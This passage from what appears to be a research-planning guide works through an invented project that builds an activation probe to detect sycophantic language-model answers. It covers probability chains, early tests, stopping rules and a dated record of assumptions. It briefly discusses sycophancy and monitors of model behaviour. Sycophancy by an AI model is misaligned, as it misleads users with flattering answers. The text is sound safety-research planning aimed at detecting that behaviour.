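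A model is most useful for objections that anyone could check with a search engine and enough time. It can look for a row that depends on a person who isn't in the table, a date that falls after a regulator's deadline, or a rival group that published last month. In FutureSearch's comparison, an ordinary Claude agent found that the European Union had begun enforcing its rules. Someone who has worked with a particular manager can better judge how that manager will react to a half-second delay.

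The team can also use planted flaws to test a model before trusting its review of the monitor's route. For example, the team can delete the manager's row, or move the company's trial to a month before the monitor is finished, and see whether the model flags the problem. If the model misses a planted flaw, the team shouldn't be reassured when the model finds nothing wrong with the other rows.

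## Changing the project after the exercise: a worked example

After a pre-mortem and a round of outside criticism, a team has a list of objections and some rough probabilities, and then has to change something. This section uses an invented project, with rounder numbers than a real team would have.

A small team plans to spend 26 weeks building a probe that flags sycophantic answers, in which a language model tells users what they want to hear. Like the lie-detecting monitor, the probe reads the model's internal activity, or activations. The project succeeds technically if the probe catches 90% of sycophantic answers from models the team can download, with few false alarms. The team hopes that an AI developer will then try the probe and change a decision because of it, such as by delaying a release.

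In the pre-mortem, everyone assumed that the probe worked and nobody cared. Two of the reasons worried the whole team. A second model might spot sycophancy just as well by reading the answers, and nobody had asked a developer what it would take to earn a trial. The team then estimated each link, assuming each time that everything above it had already happened:

| Event | Chance | Projects left out of 1,000 started |
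|---|---|---|
| The probe works on the team's own models | 0.6 | 600 |
| It still works on a frontier model, one of the most capable available | 0.5 | 300 |
| It beats a second model that reads the answer | 0.5 | 150 |
| A developer pilots it | 0.3 | 45 |
| The pilot changes a decision that would otherwise have gone differently | 0.4 | 18 |

If the research succeeds technically, the chance that it changes a decision is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.03. Including the chance of technical success, this falls to 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018. No single row looks hopeless, which is probably why the team had felt fairly good about the plan.

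### Two changes to the plan

The team had planned to compare the probe with a second model in the last two weeks. It now runs the comparison in the first two weeks with a rough probe, and stops if the probe loses. The example assumes that the test is decisive, so a probe that loses early would also have lost in week 26, and that the result is independent of technical success.

The team has to define "beats" before it runs the comparison, and the definition should include how much compute each method uses. A probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed, while a second model has to process the whole answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this saving as central to proposals for low-compute classifiers that detect misuse. A probe that catches slightly fewer sycophantic answers with a tiny fraction of the compute could still be the better choice.

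The other change is to ask a developer, before starting, what result would persuade it to pilot the probe. Suppose the developer agrees in writing that the probe must catch 80% of the sycophantic answers in a sample of real conversations, flag at most one honest answer in 100, and run on the developer's serving software. The last requirement is easy to overlook. *Undercurrent* (2026) explains that this software processes pieces of many users' requests together and reshuffles them at every step, so a probe that works in a researcher's notebook may not have its readings matched to the right answers. *Undercurrent* is a tool for solving this problem, and a team that learns of the problem in the first week can plan to use something like it.

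With a standard agreed, the team raises its estimate for the pilot from 0.3 to 0.6. Half the projects now stop after two weeks and half run for the full 26, so the expected length is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 26 = 1 + 13 = 14 weeks.

The chance that a project, once started, changes a decision is

0.5 (beats the second model) × 0.6 (technical success) × 0.5 (frontier model) × 0.6 (pilot) × 0.4 (decision) = 0.036.

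Dividing by the expected length gives the chance per week of work. It was 0.018 ÷ 26 = 0.00069 and is now 0.036 ÷ 14 = 0.00257, about 3.7 times as high. The two changes contribute almost equally:

| Plan | Expected weeks | Chance per project started | Chance per week | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 | 0.018 | 0.00069 | 1 |
| Early comparison only | 14 | 0.018 | 0.00129 | 1.9 times |
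| Developer's agreement only | 26 | 0.036 | 0.00138 | 2 times |
| Both | 14 | 0.036 | 0.00257 | 3.7 times |

The early comparison saves 12 weeks on average, but it doesn't make any project more likely to matter. The saved time is useful only if the team has something else worth doing. If the grant requires everyone to spend 26 weeks on sycophancy regardless, the two changes together only double the chance that the project matters.

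Even the better plan is unlikely to change a decision. A team that ran only projects like the original would need an average of about 28 years of work for each decision it changed, or seven and a half years with both changes to the plan.

### How much depends on the guesses

The 0.5 for beating a second model is arguably the least certain number, and some evidence suggests it is too low. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) made much the same comparison on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The best simple classifiers reading the model's activations sorted answers into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3% accuracy, compared with 60–64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text.

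This result is less conclusive than it sounds because the test favored the probes. The researchers had a model rewrite a neutral reply to be more and more sycophantic, or less and less, and used the two extremes and the neutral version for detection. Real sycophancy is usually milder than the extreme version. Another model also rated the "neutral" answers as rather sycophantic, with an average of 6 on a scale from −10 to 10, so Gemini may have lost marks for noticing this. On one of three further sets of questions, a weaker Gemini model reached 87%, only a few points behind the standard probes.

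Suppose the team nevertheless raises its estimate to 0.8. The expected length becomes 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 26 = 21.2 weeks, and the chance per project becomes 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0576. The table also shows a pessimistic estimate of 0.2:

| Chance of beating the second model | Original plan, chance per week | Revised plan, expected weeks | Revised plan, chance per week | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
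| 0.2 | 0.00028 | 6.8 | 0.00212 | 7.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.00069 | 14 | 0.00257 | 3.7 times |
| 0.8 | 0.00111 | 21.2 | 0.00272 | 2.5 times |

The size of the gain depends heavily on this guess, although the revised plan is better in every case. The original plan's chance per week varies fourfold across the table, while the revised plan's varies by less than a third. The revised plan depends much less on the guess because the team finds out in two weeks if the probe is going to lose.

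A real two-week test would not be decisive, however. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on sycophancy about facts could do much worse on sycophancy about opinions, and vice versa. Their scores fell by 0.22 to 0.30 on Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but by only 0.06 or 0.07 on a Gemma model. Training on both kinds removed the drop. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an answer agreeing with a user who is right looks much like a sycophantic one, so a probe might only be detecting agreement. The two-week test should therefore include both kinds of sycophancy and plenty of honest agreement.

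Suppose the test wrongly stops one good probe in five and lets through one bad probe in five. Half of all projects continue, as before, but only 40% of all projects continue with a good probe. The chance per project falls from 0.036 to 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0288. The chance per week is still about three times the original, so even a mediocre early test is well worth having.

The 0.6 estimate for the pilot is more doubtful, because the developers who agree might just be the ones who were already interested. If four developers in ten would agree, and those four each have a 0.6 chance of running a pilot while the others each have a 0.1 chance, the average is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. That is the same as the original estimate, so asking would not by itself have made a pilot more likely. Asking helps if the team builds something different because of the answer, or if it goes to another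 developer after a refusal.

### Testing the cheap, doubtful links early

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on planning research under uncertainty, Steinhardt recommends starting with whatever tells you most per hour about whether the project will fail. Steinhardt used to start with familiar work, as is natural, and would finish the easy parts before hitting an obstacle that made them useless. After more than a year of little progress, Steinhardt began to finish a project every four months on average, though other changes also contributed.

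The hardest part isn't always the best place to start, because it may take months to test. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard task takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If the easy task is done first and fails, the hard task's 240 minutes are saved, so the expected saving is 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes. Doing the hard task first has an expected saving of 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the easy task should narrowly come first. If the hard task took two hours, it should come first instead.

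Steinhardt thought that this calculation became unmanageable with many tasks, because you would have to compare every possible order. A simple rule avoids that comparison. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews work on how to test a system at low cost when every part has to function. The best order runs the tests from the lowest ratio of cost to chance of failure to the highest, stopping at the first failure. For Steinhardt's tasks the ratios are 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 and 240 ÷ 0.6 = 400, so the easy one again comes first.

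Steinhardt's alternative assumes that a failure can show up at any moment during a task, not just at the end. It ranks tasks by −ln(*p*) ÷ *T*, where *p* is the chance of success and *T* is the time needed. The easy task scores 0.0035 per minute and the hard one 0.0038, so it slightly favours the hard task. Both rules are sensible and they disagree by so little here that the order of the tasks hardly matters.

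For the probe, it matters a lot. Suppose that the developer is willing to help, so that the team could also check a rough probe on a frontier model early on, in four of the 26 weeks. That leaves 20 weeks for building the real thing:

| Task | Weeks | Chance of failure | Weeks ÷ chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a second model | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Check on a frontier model | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
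| Build the full probe | 20 | 0.4 | 50 |

In this order, the expected length is 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 20 = 9 weeks, and the chance per week rises to 0.036 ÷ 9 = 0.004, nearly six times the original. If the frontier model were checked before the comparison, the expected length would be 10 weeks.

The rule assumes that the results are independent. A probe that works on a second model may well be more likely to work on a frontier model too, and Ünlüyurt notes that finding the best order is computationally hard in general when results depend on one another. With only three or four links, though, a team can compare all the orders by hand.

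Often a team can learn about a task without completing it. If a dataset would take a long time to set up, Steinhardt suggests first downloading a few thousand entries and reading some by hand. A team can also temporarily replace a difficult component with something unrealistically good. To test the probe's last link, the team could show the developer 50 sycophantic answers flagged by hand, much like the invented report for the monitor's manager.

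Steinhardt also warns against giving up too easily. One failed experiment may cover only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea, and losing enthusiasm for the idea doesn't rule it out. If the rough probe loses, the team should find out why. Another week might be justified if the probe lost because it had only 100 training examples, but not if it lost because the second model made almost no mistakes.

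### Signposts and stopping rules

That extra week is dangerous if nobody has set a limit, because there will always be something else to try. Assumption-based planning, a method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army, can help. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how planners list the assumptions behind a plan, then pick out those that are both important and likely to break. For each of these, they name signposts and consider two kinds of action.

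Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates shaping and hedging actions with a dinner date. If you assume there will be a good table on the patio, you can phone ahead to reserve one. This is a shaping action because it makes the assumption more likely to hold. If you assume that an unreliable car will start, you can ask a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs, which is a hedging action that prepares you for the assumption to fail.

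For the probe, the agreement with the developer is a shaping action. Labelling the test answers carefully enough for other people to use would be a hedge that takes little extra work. If the probe loses, the team can still publish the labelled answers as a test for models that read answers, so the fortnight would not be entirely wasted.

A signpost has to be clear, which Dewar and colleagues take to mean both unambiguous and genuine. Clear signposts can be hard to find. In one imagined future, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, but they couldn't find a single event that would clearly show this, because even several UN interventions in a row might mean little. The oil company Shell did find a clear signpost. It was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic and worried that better relations with the Soviet Union would let in cheap Soviet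 gas. Its planners named several people who might lead an opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and an economist who might advise such a leader. The signpost appeared in 1985, when Gorbachev brought that economist to Moscow.

"The developer seems keen" is ambiguous, and it might not be genuine either, since people are polite. A signed standard is better. The team could write down these signposts, along with what it will do if they don't appear:

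| By | Signpost | If it hasn't happened |
|---|---|---|
| The day before work starts | A named person at a developer has approved a written standard for a pilot | Ask two other developers, and don't start if both refuse |
| End of week 2 | The rough probe beats the second model by the agreed definition | Take one more week if there is a known fault to fix, otherwise stop |
| End of week 14 | The probe catches 75% of sycophantic answers on the team's own models | Ask the developer whether a weaker probe would be any use, and stop if not |
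| End of week 22 | The probe meets the standard on the developer's model | Spend two weeks writing up why, then stop |
| Three months after the project ends | The pilot has begun | Ask why not, record the answer and stop offering support |

The right-hand column gives a stopping rule for each signpost. The team should agree on these rules early, because by week 14 they will be attached to a half-built probe. The arithmetic above ignores the later rules, which would shorten the average project a little further.

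Somebody also has to watch for each signpost, and Dewar and colleagues note that the planners aren't always the best people to do it. The researchers can easily check whether the probe meets the standard. But they might not hear for months if the developer moves its sycophancy work to another department, so they should ask their contact at the developer to tell them.

The RAND planners decide when to act by asking how soon an assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the remedy would take. By this reasoning, the team should seek the developer's agreement immediately. The developer could lose interest at any time, possibly without saying so, and finding another might take two months.

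Nobody has shown that plans made this way turn out better. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and they judged theirs by whether planners found it useful. Planners' opinions are weak evidence, but the stopping rule in week 2 needs less evidence because its savings can be calculated.

### A dated record

Before starting, the team should write down and date the table of links, each person's estimates, the definition of a win against the second model, the stopping rules, and a sentence on what it expects to happen without the project. The team should not edit these entries afterwards. Anyone who changes their mind adds a new entry underneath. Giving a copy to a funder or a friend makes it harder to change the record later.

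The sentence about what would happen anyway matters most in the long run. Suppose that two years later the developer announces that it uses a probe to catch sycophancy. The team will want to take credit, and without a record everyone would remember the developer's earlier plans however they preferred. If the team wrote "Their own staff have started on a probe and will probably finish by autumn 2027", it can claim to have sped up the work by a few months at best. If it wrote "They told us they had no plans for this", its claim to credit is much stronger.

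People lose track of their assumptions even when they aren't trying to impress anyone. Dewar describes organisations that carry out a plan successfully and then forget the assumptions that made it work, which become unquestioned habits. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith ran into a smaller version of the problem after expert forecasters reviewed his report on AI risk. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), he writes that their lower estimates should change his mind less if he had expected them. He thinks he would have expected them, but he had not written down a forecast.

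A record also helps a team learn how good its guesses are. Steinhardt calls the probabilities in the essay "completely made up", but reports being able to estimate how long a task will take with an average error of about 30% after a few weeks of logging predictions and results. The probe team can't check its 0.036 this way, because even if that estimate were right, the predicted outcome usually wouldn't happen, but it can check the individual links. If it gives ten projects a 0.5 chance of beating a simpler method and only one does, it should lower that estimate for later projects.

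### The objection to multiplying

Some people distrust the whole calculation. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which Yudkowsky wrote before the nomination was settled, uses Silver's estimate as an example of how people talk themselves into tiny probabilities. By then Trump had passed four stages, so Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

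Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes. People forget that each estimate should assume success at all the earlier stages, and even when they remember, they don't adjust enough for how surprising that success would be. They overlook other ways to reach the same outcome. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so adding stages can make anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds of reviving frozen people ridiculous. Kaufman, a software engineer, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He accepts that all three mistakes are possible but denies having made them, and argues that breaking an estimate into steps generally helps. Businesses do it to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and it works better than guessing the total. It also makes people think about steps they would otherwise have taken for granted.

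Experiments don't settle whether breaking an estimate into parts makes it more accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting an estimate into factors to be multiplied improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six others. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions more accurately and consistently when they went through conditional steps. Answering such questions is very different from predicting a developer's decisions in 2028, and the title claim of *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* seems right.

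Carlsmith's forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 1%, but multiplying their median answers for the six premises gives about 0.2%. Part of this fivefold gap may arise because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Still, it would help for everyone on a team to write down a direct estimate for the whole route before seeing the product. If someone writes 15% and the table gives 3%, the team should find out which row that person disagrees with.

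For the probe, small errors in the estimates compound. If the estimates for all four links after technical success are ten percentage points too low, the true figure is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.072, not 0.03. If they are ten points too high, it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0096. The true figure is therefore between about 1% and 7%, assuming that no estimate is off by more than ten points.

Other routes raise the figure too. A developer might read the paper and build its own probe without running a pilot. Suppose this would change a decision 10% of the time if the probe works on a frontier model and beats the alternative. Under the same two conditions, the pilot route has a 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 chance of success, so the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.208. Both conditions hold with probability 0.25, so the overall chance is 0.25 × 0.208 = 0.052 instead of 0.03. The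 objection is therefore right that a single chain understates the team's chances.

*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, listing many routes and so inflating the total probability. Ten vague extra routes with a 2% chance each would give about an 18% chance that at least one works if they were independent, which they almost never are. An extra route should count only once it has its own table, with names and dates.

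The decision to change the plan doesn't depend much on the total. Technical success, the frontier model and the final decision appear in both versions of the calculation, so they cancel out when the team compares the two versions. The 3.7 comes only from the pilot estimates and the early comparison. Even if those other links make the 0.03 five times too low, the team should still run the comparison in week one.

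### Small chances and large payoffs

A 1.8% chance may also be good enough. If a project has a 1.8% chance of preventing something a thousand times as bad as a typical software fault, its expected benefit is equivalent to preventing 18 such faults. A safer project with a 30% chance of preventing 20 faults has an expected benefit of 6. Plenty of alignment research has a small chance of a very large benefit, and a team that rejected every project with less than a 10% chance of success would miss some of the best ones.

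This is a good reason to choose an unlikely project, but not to keep a bad plan for it. The benefit of a changed decision is the same whichever order the team does the work in, so the larger that benefit is, the more the team loses by leaving the comparison until week 25. Steinhardt similarly argues that researchers who can quickly rule out ideas can reasonably try more improbable ones.

The payoff must also be the value of the event in the table's last row, which is only that a developer changes one decision about a sycophantic model. Preventing a catastrophe would be worth an enormous amount, but the team would need to add several more links, each with its own probability, to get from that decision to preventing a catastrophe.

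Before building the model, Kaufman guarded against wishful thinking by choosing the probability that would justify signing up to be frozen. The probe team could do the same by writing "We'll go ahead if the chance is above 1%" in its record before multiplying any probabilities. If the team sets the threshold after seeing a result of 1.8%, it will very likely choose one that the result passes, such as 1.5%.
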